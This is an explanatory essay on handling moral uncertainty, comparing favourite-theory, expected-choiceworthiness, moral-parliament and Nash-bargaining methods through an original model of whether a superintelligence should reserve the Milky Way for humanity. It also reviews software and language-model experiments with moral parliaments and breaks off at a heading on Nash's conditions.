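# Moral parliaments, bargaining between moral theories, and a protected share for humanity

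## The problem: dividing the future when the true moral theory is unknown

Moral uncertainty is the state of not knowing which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. Nobody will settle such questions soon, and people have to act in the meantime, so philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how a person should choose while the doubt lasts. Some propose an imaginary negotiation, in which the person pictures a representative for each moral theory she finds plausible, lets the representatives vote or bargain, and does what they would agree on.

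Writing on superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, offers a much larger case than Alice's. Such a system might one day decide what happens to all the matter and energy that could ever be reached from Earth. Some moral theories imply that the best use of those resources leaves no room for human beings, while others give humanity's survival a special importance, so that more good elsewhere does not simply make up for its loss. Someone who takes both kinds of theory seriously needs a way to divide the future between them.

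### A galaxy for humanity

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked which final goal people should give a superintelligence if they could choose any goal. He thought it reckless to write down a favourite moral theory. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and a mistake in the goal could last forever. He therefore looked at goals that leave part of the moral thinking to the AI. Under the goal he called moral rightness, the AI uses its greater intelligence to work out what is morally right and does it. Under a looser goal, moral permissibility, the AI picks, from all the actions that morality allows, the one that humanity would prefer if people knew more and had thought longer. It shuts itself down if the instruction turns out to have no clear meaning.

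How much humanity would lose under either goal depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, the AI can respect them and still give people most of what they want. If only the best available action is permissible, human wishes may count for little or nothing. Bostrom illustrated the danger with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an action is right if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that acted on this theory might convert the reachable universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. This would probably kill everyone, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

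A later paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), explains why human brains would do so badly in this comparison. Hunger and libido regulate human pleasures, and boredom dulls them. Computer chips already run at clock speeds millions of times faster than neurons fire. In one hypothetical case, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life.

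Bostrom then pointed out that sparing humanity would sacrifice little pleasure. If people kept the Milky Way as a preserve and let the AI turn everything else into hedonium, about a hundred billion galaxies would still go to maximising pleasure, and in the remaining one humans and other animals could build civilisations that last for billions of years. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option. He conceded that anyone who prefers it does not put morality above everything else in every case, but thought they could still give morality great weight.

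The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disputed that last claim. The hundred billion other galaxies fare the same under both plans, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Keeping it for humanity might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which Häggström thought would be far worse than any immoral act in history. He compared the argument that one galaxy is a tiny fraction of the total to a murderer's excuse that more than seven billion other people are still alive. Still, he admitted that he shared Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy.

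Häggström's objection looks correct to somebody who is certain of hedonistic consequentialism. The theory adds up pleasure, and the amount lost in the Milky Way is the same however many other galaxies there are. A commenter on Katja Grace's (2015) *Superintelligence 24*, a reading-group post about the same chapter, argued in reply to him that a finite loss makes no difference in an infinite universe. Another commenter pointed out that no finite action would ever matter by that reasoning. The first commenter made a better point in passing, that people might remain unsure about morality even after the AI had thought about it at length.

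In Bostrom's illustration, hedonistic consequentialism is true and the AI knows it. But he added in a note that the size of the sacrifice depends on how the AI divides its confidence among ethical theories. If the AI is uncertain, the question of what to do with the Milky Way becomes a disagreement between moral theories rather than a conflict between human interests and morality. Hedonistic consequentialism is an aggregative theory, meaning it adds up value over all beings, so more resources always allow more good. Human-protective theories instead give special weight to humans surviving and living well.

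### Two simple rules

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a theory a credence, which ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false has a credence of 0.5 in it.

The simplest rule for acting on credences is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this rule My Favorite Theory, and they show that its verdicts can depend on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, and 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires the killing and is much the same theory as Bostrom's hedonistic consequentialism. Under the rule, she should kill. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism has two slightly different forms, both of which require the killing, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids the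 killing now has her highest credence, so under the rule she should not kill.

The rule also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a choice about whether to harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. The decision-maker has a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which harming them is right and standing by is slightly wrong, and 0.49 in a theory on which harming them is gravely wrong and standing by is fine. If she follows her favourite theory, she does the harm, which seems reckless.

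The paper recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence in each. For illustration, suppose a slight wrong scores −1, a grave wrong −100 and a permissible act 0. Harming the people then has an expected score of 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × (−100) = −49. Standing by has an expected score of 0.51 × (−1) + 0.49 × 0 = −0.51, so the rule favours standing by.

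The main argument for this rule is that expected value is already the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts, and moral uncertainty does not seem different enough to need another method. A person may not even know which of the two kinds of uncertainty she has. If she wonders whether it is wrong to eat chicken, she could be unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat it.

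### Why some philosophers turned to bargaining

The difficulty is that the calculation above put both theories on one scale. A theory of this kind fixes its numbers only up to a choice of unit and zero point. If a function CW represents its judgements, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c. We can therefore divide all of the second theory's numbers by 1,000 without changing any of that theory's own comparisons. This turns the grave wrong from −100 into −0.1. Harming the people then scores about −0.05, while standing by still scores −0.51, so the recommendation reverses. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for the preferences of different minds, which also can't be compared without some extra structure that puts them on a common scale.

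In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) gave an example measured in units of happiness. Total utilitarianism holds that one should maximise the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism that one should maximise the average. An action might add 5 units to the total and take 2 units off the average, for instance by creating a happy person who is less happy than the people already alive. Expected utility theory does not settle how confident one must be in each theory before the action becomes right, because a unit of total happiness and a unit of average happiness are different things. Some moral theories also hold that people should not always maximise expected utility.

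Even when moral theories share a common scale, weighting them by credence can let a theory that someone almost entirely disbelieves decide their choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.999 in a theory on which option X is better by 10 units, and 0.001 in a theory on which option Y is better by a million. The first theory contributes 9.99 units in favour of X and the second contributes 1,000 in favour of Y, so Y is chosen. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, report that a bargaining model seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism.

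Bostrom's post suggested a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates make deals before they vote. He claimed only that this metaphor "seems to get things roughly right." Its appeal is that an improbable theory can prevail on the few issues that matter most by its own standards and give way on the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the voting with the Nash solution, a formula from bargaining theory.

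None of this proves that bargaining is the better method. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral theories can often be meaningfully compared, and that there is a principled way to put them on one scale even when they can't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that maximising expected choiceworthiness was superior, but were more neutral in the published version (2024). Their bargaining model behaves in many of the hoped-for ways, but so does a version of expected choiceworthiness that bases its common scale on the structure of each theory's own judgements. They leave open which is better.

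### A model with two theories

We can compare these methods on the Milky Way case with a small model. The model and the results derived from it below are original work built on published methods.

There are two theories. On theory A, which is aggregative, every unit of resources is equally valuable, and resources that go to humans count as lost. (This is a simplification, because a galaxy full of happy people would have some value on an aggregative theory. On Häggström's figures, it would be about one part in 10²¹ of what hedonium could achieve there.) On theory H, which is human-protective, what matters is that humanity has enough to survive and flourish. One galaxy is enough, more adds nothing, and what happens in the other galaxies does not matter.

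Write h for the share of all resources that goes to humans, and s for the satiation point, the share beyond which nothing more is gained on theory H. Write p for the credence in H, so that the credence in A is 1 − p. The utilities, which measure how good an outcome is according to each theory, are then:

- Theory A: 1 − h
- Theory H: h/s if h is at most s, and 1 if h is larger

Bostrom's count of galaxies gives an s of one in 100 billion, or 10⁻¹¹. The value of p, 0.1, is an assumption chosen to make the human-protective theory a clear minority but not a negligible one.

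| Human share h | Utility on theory A | Utility on theory H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Half a galaxy | 0.999999999995 | 0.5 |
| One galaxy | 0.99999999999 | 1 |
| Everything | 0 | 1 |

The third row nearly satisfies both theories. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar choice. Rebecca is evenly split between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it is a life of self-realisation. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure study and dedication, or a middle path on which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she clearly should take the middle path. However, Rebecca's credences are equal, whereas theory A has nine times the credence of theory H in the model.

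Neither simple rule gives a dependable answer here. The favourite-theory rule gives humanity nothing, because A has a credence of 0.9. But aggregative theories come in many versions. If the 0.9 is split evenly over ten of them, each has 0.09, so H becomes the favourite with its 0.1 and humans get their galaxy.

Under expected choiceworthiness, the result depends on the common scale used to compare the theories. Let k be the ratio of the total stakes on theory A to the total stakes on theory H. Giving humans the galaxy then adds 0.1 to the expected value and subtracts 0.9 × k × 10⁻¹¹. The two amounts are equal when k is about 11 billion. Humanity receives the whole galaxy if k is lower than that and nothing if it is higher. The rule never recommends giving humanity half the galaxy, except in an exact tie.

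Reasonable-looking scales fall on both sides of the line. If the utilities in the table are already comparable, k is 1, and humans would keep the galaxy even if the credence in H were only one in ten billion. If instead one thriving being counts as one unit on both theories, Häggström's numbers make k about 10³², and humans would lose the galaxy even if the credence in A were only one in 10²⁰. In each case, a theory with almost no credence would determine what happens to the Milky Way.

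A bargain between representatives of A and H might avoid this, because each would judge a proposal only by their own theory. It is much less clear what humanity would get. Giving humanity the whole galaxy would fully satisfy the representative of H, and the representative of A would lose only one part in 100 billion. But that is still a loss, and if the galaxy is the only thing under discussion, the representative of H has nothing to offer in return. Humanity could get part of the galaxy, a chance of getting it (say, one in ten), or nothing. Much depends on what would happen if the two failed to agree, and on whether they are also negotiating over other decisions.

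Nobody seems to have published a full answer for this case, although the search was not exhaustive. The nearest published examples are about a person's own money. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a paper on the Happier Lives Institute's website, considers a donor divided between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours work for the future. She might split her earnings according to her credences. *Wheeling and dealing* (Michael Plant, 2022) likewise explores a bargain in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence. Splitting the universe this way would allot ten billion galaxies to theory H, when one is enough.

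## How a moral parliament votes and makes deals

Bostrom first suggested a moral parliament in 2006, and his 2009 blog post described it in only a few paragraphs. No one stated the idea formally until Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), which proposed a specific way for the delegates to vote.

In the post's example, someone gives a probability of 10% to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests. These happen to be the same proportions as in the galaxy model. Bostrom thought this person might donate some income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, and otherwise live selfishly.

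Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists' 90 of 100 delegates could win every vote, so they would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom and Ord avoided this problem by imagining that the delegates are wrong about how the parliament decides.

### The procedure

Newberry and Ord's version has five steps:

1. Each theory receives delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. In the simplest case there are 100, one for each percentage point.
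2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion.
4. The delegates believe that a lottery now picks the winner, and that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance. Newberry and Ord call this rule proportional chances voting.
5. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

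Small groups have some power because delegates falsely believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 10 delegates intend to vote for something that the other 90 dread, the 90 think it has a 10% chance of happening, so they have a reason to offer the 10 something better. Suppose two theories have half the delegates each. One rates three options at 0, 99 and 100, and the other rates them at 100, 99 and 0. Without a deal, each side expects 50. If they agree on the middle option, both get 99.

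That example comes from Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They used it against Random Dictator, a method that picks one theory by lottery and chooses that theory's favourite option. Random Dictator would never choose the middle option. Newberry and Ord reply that their delegates bargain before they vote, so the winning ballot may well be a compromise.

Ecoffet and Lehman also explain why a real lottery would be dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever, and the lottery gives that option a one-in-a-thousand chance at every decision, there is a 63% chance that it wins at least once in a thousand decisions. Counting votes in the ordinary way removes this risk. Members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate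 that they never find out.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Under Human Welfare, a form of utilitarianism, only human welfare matters. Under Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter too, but clams are negligible. Under Animal Welfare, pigs and clams both matter too. Under No Pork, eating pork is always wrong.

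| View | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

Kira's favourite theory is Human Welfare, so under the favourite-theory rule she orders the pork pie. Another simple rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. Both rules ignore the stakes. If Human Welfare is true, she risks only a slightly less enjoyable dinner. On the other views, she might take part in the slaughter of animals that matter morally, or break an absolute prohibition.

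Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, though they admit that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict. Everyone except the Human Welfare delegates wants to avoid the pork pie, the Animal Welfare delegates also want to avoid the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

The curry looks much less likely to win once we count the votes. The Human Welfare delegates rank it last and would rather take the lottery. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates slightly prefer the linguine, and the ten Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer them in exchange for their votes. That leaves the curry with at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork. If all the No Pork delegates back it, the pork pie gets 40 votes and the linguine and curry get 30 each, so Kira eats pork. If they back the linguine instead, it wins with 50.

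The curry can win if the parliament is also deciding something that the Human Welfare delegates care about more than dinner. They could then give up the pork pie in exchange for votes on the other motion, a kind of trade that Newberry and Ord allow. But in a vote on dinner alone, the Animal Welfare delegates have nothing to offer in return, however much they want a deal.

### Choices that go round in a circle

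Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament's judgements can be intransitive, meaning it may choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank the options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, theories 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and theories 2 and 3 prefer Z to X, so in pairwise votes each option loses to another by two to one.

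Someone who follows the parliament through a series of separate decisions can therefore end up with a set of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another set she could have chosen. Settling all her decisions at once would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any method for handling uncertainty about facts must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, excessively timid, or intransitive.

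This kind of circle can't occur with only two theories. The galaxy vote has a different problem, which also concerns the options on the ballot.

### The vote on the galaxy

The galaxy model gives 90 delegates to theory A and 10 to theory H. The model and the results below are original work. Suppose first that the delegates vote between hedonium everywhere and the preserve, in which humans get the Milky Way and hedonium fills the rest.

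A's delegates believe the preserve has a 10% chance of winning without a deal, so they expect to lose 0.1 × 10⁻¹¹ of all resources, or a tenth of a galaxy. If they agree to the preserve, they lose a whole galaxy for certain. They refuse, the vote is 90 to 10, and humanity gets nothing.

In general, A's delegates expect to lose p·s without a deal and s with one. Since p is less than 1, they refuse a deal however small s is. If one planet were enough for humanity, A's delegates would refuse even if H's delegates asked for only that.

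Offering H only part of the galaxy does not help either. A's delegates would give up at most a tenth of it, since that is what they expect to lose anyway. H's delegates would want more than a tenth, because they think they already have a 10% chance of the whole. Newberry and Ord see the parliament's ability to find middle options as an advantage over expected choiceworthiness, which tends to favour extremes. The parliament can't find one here, because value on theory H rises in a straight line up to one galaxy. If the first few stars mattered most, there would be room for a deal. For instance, if the value of a share h were the square root of h/s, anything between a hundredth and a tenth of the galaxy would suit both sides.

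A third option is a universe run entirely for humans. On theory H, this is exactly as good as the preserve, because galaxies beyond the first add no value. If H's delegates would vote for this option without a deal, A's delegates expect to lose a tenth of everything, or ten billion galaxies, so they do far better by conceding one galaxy. If all 100 delegates vote for the preserve, humans keep the Milky Way, and H's delegates gain too, because their chance of getting all they need rises from 10% to 100%.

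If c is the share that H's delegates would otherwise vote for, A's delegates are willing to concede the galaxy when s is less than p × c. When p is 0.1, c has to be more than ten galaxies.

| H's delegates otherwise vote for | A's expected loss without a deal | Do A's delegates concede one galaxy? |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 0.1 galaxies | No |
| Ten galaxies | 1 galaxy | Indifferent |
| A hundred galaxies | 10 galaxies | Yes |
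| Everything | 10 billion galaxies | Yes |

The whole effect depends on the false belief about the lottery. If A's delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, they would refuse in every row.

The false belief can also hurt H's delegates. Suppose one A delegate offers to vote for the preserve if all ten H delegates switch to it from the human-run universe. H's delegates think this raises their chance of getting what they need from 10% to 11%. A's delegates think it cuts their expected loss from ten billion galaxies to about a tenth of one. Both sides think they gain, but the preserve loses the vote 89 to 11 and humans get nothing. The preserve would need votes from at least 41 of A's delegates to win a majority. H's delegates could hold out for that many, since each extra vote would add only a hundredth of a galaxy to A's expected loss. But they don't know they need a majority,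 and the procedure does not specify how hard each side bargains. A formula such as the Nash solution would specify how the two sides divide the gains.

### Should H's delegates ask for more than they need?

It seems odd that humans keep the galaxy only if H's delegates are prepared to vote for more than ten times as much. This looks like strategic voting, a problem Newberry and Ord mention in a footnote. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that most voting systems give voters an incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Newberry and Ord suggest that, because the delegates are imaginary, one could stipulate that they don't vote strategically.

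MacAskill made a stronger argument in 2016, which Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* quotes. Moral theories are not agents and cannot hide their rankings of the options. If a decision-maker pretended that a theory ranked the options differently, she would only be deceiving herself.

This rules out claiming that a human-run universe is better than the preserve on theory H. But H's delegates can vote for the human-run universe without claiming that, because their theory ranks the two options equally and honesty alone does not determine how they should break a tie. If just one of the ten voted that way, A's delegates would expect to lose about a billion galaxies and would gladly concede one to avoid that. So humans lose the galaxy only if H's delegates consistently choose the most modest option that satisfies them, or something close to it.

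A small change to theory H removes the tie. Suppose one galaxy provides 99% of the possible value and all the others together provide the last 1%. The delegates can now sincerely vote for the human-run universe, because they like it best. They would still accept the preserve, since a certain 0.99 is much better than a 10% chance of 1. The delegates of this slightly greedier theory get their galaxy, while delegates who want one galaxy and honestly ask for one get nothing. This outcome is hard to defend as a way of respecting moral theories.

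Wanting more helps a theory's delegates only up to a point. If value on theory H rose in proportion to humanity's share of the universe, H's delegates would give up the lottery only for more than a tenth of it. A's delegates would offer at most a tenth, so there would again be no deal.

One might object that H's delegates commit extortion when they threaten to vote for galaxies they don't need. Rethink Priorities asks whether a bargaining model should allow extortion and, if not, how to prohibit it formally. The answer depends on what counts as the outcome without an agreement.

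H's delegates can win without asking for more than they need if the aggregative theories disagree among themselves. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament avoids the counting problem of the favourite-theory rule, because 90 delegates for one theory have the same effect as nine for each of ten versions, as long as all ten versions have the same view of the choice. But the versions might disagree about what to fill the galaxies with. On theory H, what happens outside the Milky Way does not matter, so H's delegates can offer to vote for a plan that includes a preserve and gives one version control of all the other galaxies, if that version's nine delegates do the same.

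By giving up one galaxy, those nine delegates raise their version's chance of winning from 9% to 19%. H's chance rises from 10% to 19%. If nobody else makes a deal, the preserve wins with 19 votes against nine for each of the other versions. The other delegates might merge into a larger bloc or make their own offers for H's votes. Still, H's delegates would have something to trade, which they don't when A's delegates all agree.

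### What happened when researchers wrote the rules into software

The human-run universe loses the three-way vote, but including it can change the winner from hedonium to the preserve. Voting theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of reversal in one of the earliest software tests of moral uncertainty.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Each moral theory had its own reward function, and the researchers fixed the credence in each theory in advance. The test cases were small grid-world versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch that sends it into a bystander. Under utilitarianism all harms count, while under their simple version of deontology only harms the agent causes count.

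One of the two voting methods tested was Nash voting, which is different from the Nash solution. A learning program represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes for or against each action, and the system weights the votes by credence. When there was only one decision to make, both programs spent their whole budgets because they had no later decision to save votes for, so the theory with the higher credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing in advance how many people would be on the track in the second, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second problem if the stakes of the first were low.

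Under Nash voting, the agent also failed to compromise. In a harder version of the trolley problem, it could push a large man in front of the trolley, send the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores for these options were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. Sending the trolley towards two people looks like a reasonable compromise when X is large, but apart from minor artefacts the agent only pushed the man or did nothing. It occasionally chose the compromise when the programs did not know during training which opposing theory they would face.

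The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, and adds them up weighted by credence. It does not let the programs vote tactically. It found the compromise easily when the credences were similar. But when the researchers added a "doomsday" button to the ordinary trolley problem, the agent often stopped flipping the switch, even though neither theory ever favoured pressing the button. Nash voting did not have this problem.

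A simplified calculation for a single decision with five people on the track shows why. Flipping the switch scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −5 for the utilitarian and 0 for the deontologist. With only these two options, rescaling makes the disagreement equally large on both theories, so the one with more than half the credence wins. Adding the option of pressing the button, which scores −300 for the utilitarian and −10 for the deontologist, stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the difference between one victim and five almost vanishes. The agent then flips the switch only if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.89.

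Variance voting treats the galaxy the same way. If the only options are hedonium everywhere and the preserve, hedonium wins, because rescaling makes A's loss of a galaxy as large as H's gain, and A has nine times H's credence. If a human-run universe is also an option, the loss of one galaxy is tiny on A's scale, and the preserve wins.

Ecoffet and Lehman did not pick a best method. They expected that several methods would be reasonable, because impossibility results in voting theory imply that no method has every desirable property. Their programs could not talk or make explicit deals, so the experiments tested ways of voting under moral uncertainty but not Newberry and Ord's procedure.

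In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, released the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which lets users compare methods of deciding on charitable spending. The user assigns delegates to worldviews, chooses from 19 hypothetical projects and selects a decision rule. Using a 2019 survey, the team built an example parliament that roughly reflects the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. Two-thirds of the delegates are utilitarians, and a quarter of those hold that only reducing suffering matters. The parliament divides a budget among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

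| Method | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Global catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Many projects, but little for the usual global health ones |
| Separate budgets, or Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The worldviews and their delegates are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the method. The results also depend on assumptions about the projects. When the team multiplied the potential effects of one project, a campaign to raise awareness of existential threats, by ten, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. The projects are invented, and the team found it hard to agree on the scores, so the table is better evidence of how sensitive the results are than of where to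 donate.

Some of the tool's voting rules also lead to the galaxy preserve. In approval voting, delegates can support as many options as they like, and by default they approve of anything that gives them at least 80% of the best possible value. A's delegates approve of the preserve, which gives them 99.999999999%, and so do H's. It gets 100 approvals, against 90 for hedonium everywhere. Adding the human-run universe to the ballot doesn't change the result, because only H's ten delegates approve of it. But if the ballot lists other ways of dividing the universe, any human share from 0.8 of a galaxy to 20 billion galaxies also gets 100 approvals, so these options tie. If delegates approve only of their ideal outcome, humans get nothing.

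The tool also includes the Borda count, which MacAskill defended in 2016 as the best voting method for moral uncertainty. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. These scores are weighted by credence. With three options on the ballot, hedonium scores 1.6, the preserve 0.1 and the human-run universe −1.7. But each extra human domain larger than the preserve lowers hedonium's score under theory H. With 17 such domains on the ballot, the preserve wins 14.5 to 14.4.

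The results for the galaxy are as follows:

| Rule | Two options: hedonium or preserve | Human-run universe added |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins, no deals | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ranked choice voting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Borda count | Nothing | Nothing |
| Variance voting | Nothing | One galaxy |
| Moral parliament, if H's delegates would otherwise vote for everything | Nothing | One galaxy, if enough of A's delegates join the deal |
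| Approval voting at 80% | One galaxy | One galaxy |

Newberry and Ord largely leave the choice of options to common sense. In the galaxy case, whoever writes the ballot could decide humanity's fate by omitting an option that nobody expects to win.

### Parliaments of language models

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggested using an automated moral parliament to steer AI agents. For instance, an AI might simulate a parliament in which 40% of the delegates are utilitarians, 30% are Kantians and 30% are virtue ethicists. Hendrycks expected this to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but not to guarantee good outcomes.

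In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a moral parliament of language models. Each delegate has a component that writes an answer, one that edits the other delegates' answers, and one that scores answers from 0 to 1 by the delegate's moral theory. They tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and human-chosen scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked them to score 20 more. The summed squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, or typical errors of 0.22 to 0.25 per score. Models that gave a single score for all three theories had summed squared errors of 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6.

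We can learn little about parliaments from the comparison, because a single score cannot match three different targets. One of the example answers, that lying to prevent harm is acceptable, has target scores of 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics, so even the best single score leaves an error of 0.53 on that question. The baseline models also saw no examples. The proposed system selects the answer with the highest total score, weighted by credence, which amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness rather than holding a final vote like Newberry and Ord's.

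No published experiment appears to have run the full procedure with language models, including unequal numbers of delegates, deals and a believed lottery. More recent work suggests what might go wrong. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models standard moral dilemmas, alone and in groups, and found the groups more utilitarian, a tendency human groups share. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one format has two models take turns giving verdicts for up to four rounds, stopping as soon as they agree. As the title indicates, the rules of the exchange affect the verdict. A model representing theory H might therefore give way because of how the models talk to one another, without getting anything in return.

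Groups that aim at consensus can also agree on statements that are too weak. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, each AI agent represents one person, proposes statements the group might share, and ranks everyone's proposals. The developers compare the result to a popularity contest, which tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to but that may not be useful.

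All of these systems also assume that someone can settle each theory's number of delegates in advance. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on the situation. Consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can predict what its actions will do, and often it can't. By this reasoning, theory A might deserve fewer than 90 delegates when the AI is unsure what converting a galaxy would achieve.

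However, Szabo and Modgil show that varying the weights can violate the weak Pareto principle, on which an option should not win if every theory favours another. The following example is not theirs. Suppose that two situations are equally likely. On theory 1, option X is worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second. On theory 2, it is worth 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Option Y is worth 4 in both situations on both theories. Both theories favour X, which averages 5 to Y's 4. But if theory 1 has 90% of the weight in the first situation and theory 2 has 90% in the second, X has a weighted value of only 1 in each, and Y wins.

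## How a Nash bargain divides resources

How a parliament divides the universe depends on how hard each side bargains, which Newberry and Ord's procedure leaves open. Economists have a standard formula for the outcome of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree how to share the gain. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the two people with moral theories.

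### The formula

As in the parliament, each theory has an imaginary representative, but the representatives bargain instead of voting. They choose from a list of options, including lotteries between options. Each option has a value on each theory, and each theory has a credence. The threat point is the outcome assumed to follow if the representatives do not agree.

The values come from each theory's judgements about gambles. If an option is as good on some theory as a coin flip between the theory's best and worst outcomes, its value is halfway between the values of those two outcomes. In the galaxy model, Theory H's utility of h/s therefore means that, on that theory, half a galaxy for certain is as good as an even chance of a whole galaxy or nothing.

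An option's gain on a theory is its value minus the value of the threat point. The Nash solution is the option with the highest score, where

score = (gain on theory 1)^(credence in theory 1) × (gain on theory 2)^(credence in theory 2) × …

Options that are worse than the threat point on any theory do not qualify.

Because the formula multiplies the gains, it favours even divisions. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) compares an option that gives each of two parties a gain of 4 with one that gives them gains of 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both cases, but the product is 16 for the first option and 12 for the second.

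The exponents give more weight to theories with more credence. Suppose each of the parliament's 100 delegates contributes one factor to the product, equal to the gain of the theory they represent. With 90 delegates for A and ten for H, the product is (A's gain)^90 × (H's gain)^10, and whichever option maximises this also maximises (A's gain)^0.9 × (H's gain)^0.1. Only percentage changes in the gains matter. For small changes, losing 1% of A's gain raises the product if H's gain grows by more than 9%.

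Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the formula is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm grows more slowly as the gain increases, so the bargain penalises options that are good on one theory and poor on another. Suppose someone is evenly split between two theories. Option X has an expected value of 1.5 on both, while option Y has 2 on one and 1 on the other. If the numbers share a scale, the two options have the same expected choiceworthiness, but X has a Nash score of 1.5 and Y only about 1.41.

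Not every moral theory fits the formula, because not every theory ranks gambles by their average value. Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* mentions theories that give extra weight to a gamble's worst possible result, and cites Sergio Tenenbaum's argument that the best version of deontology may not rank gambles by average value either. This matters for dividing the galaxy, because a theory that protects humanity could well give extra weight to the chance of extinction, though Theory H in the model doesn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to adapt the formula to such theories, but expected choiceworthiness has the same problem.

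### Nash's four conditions

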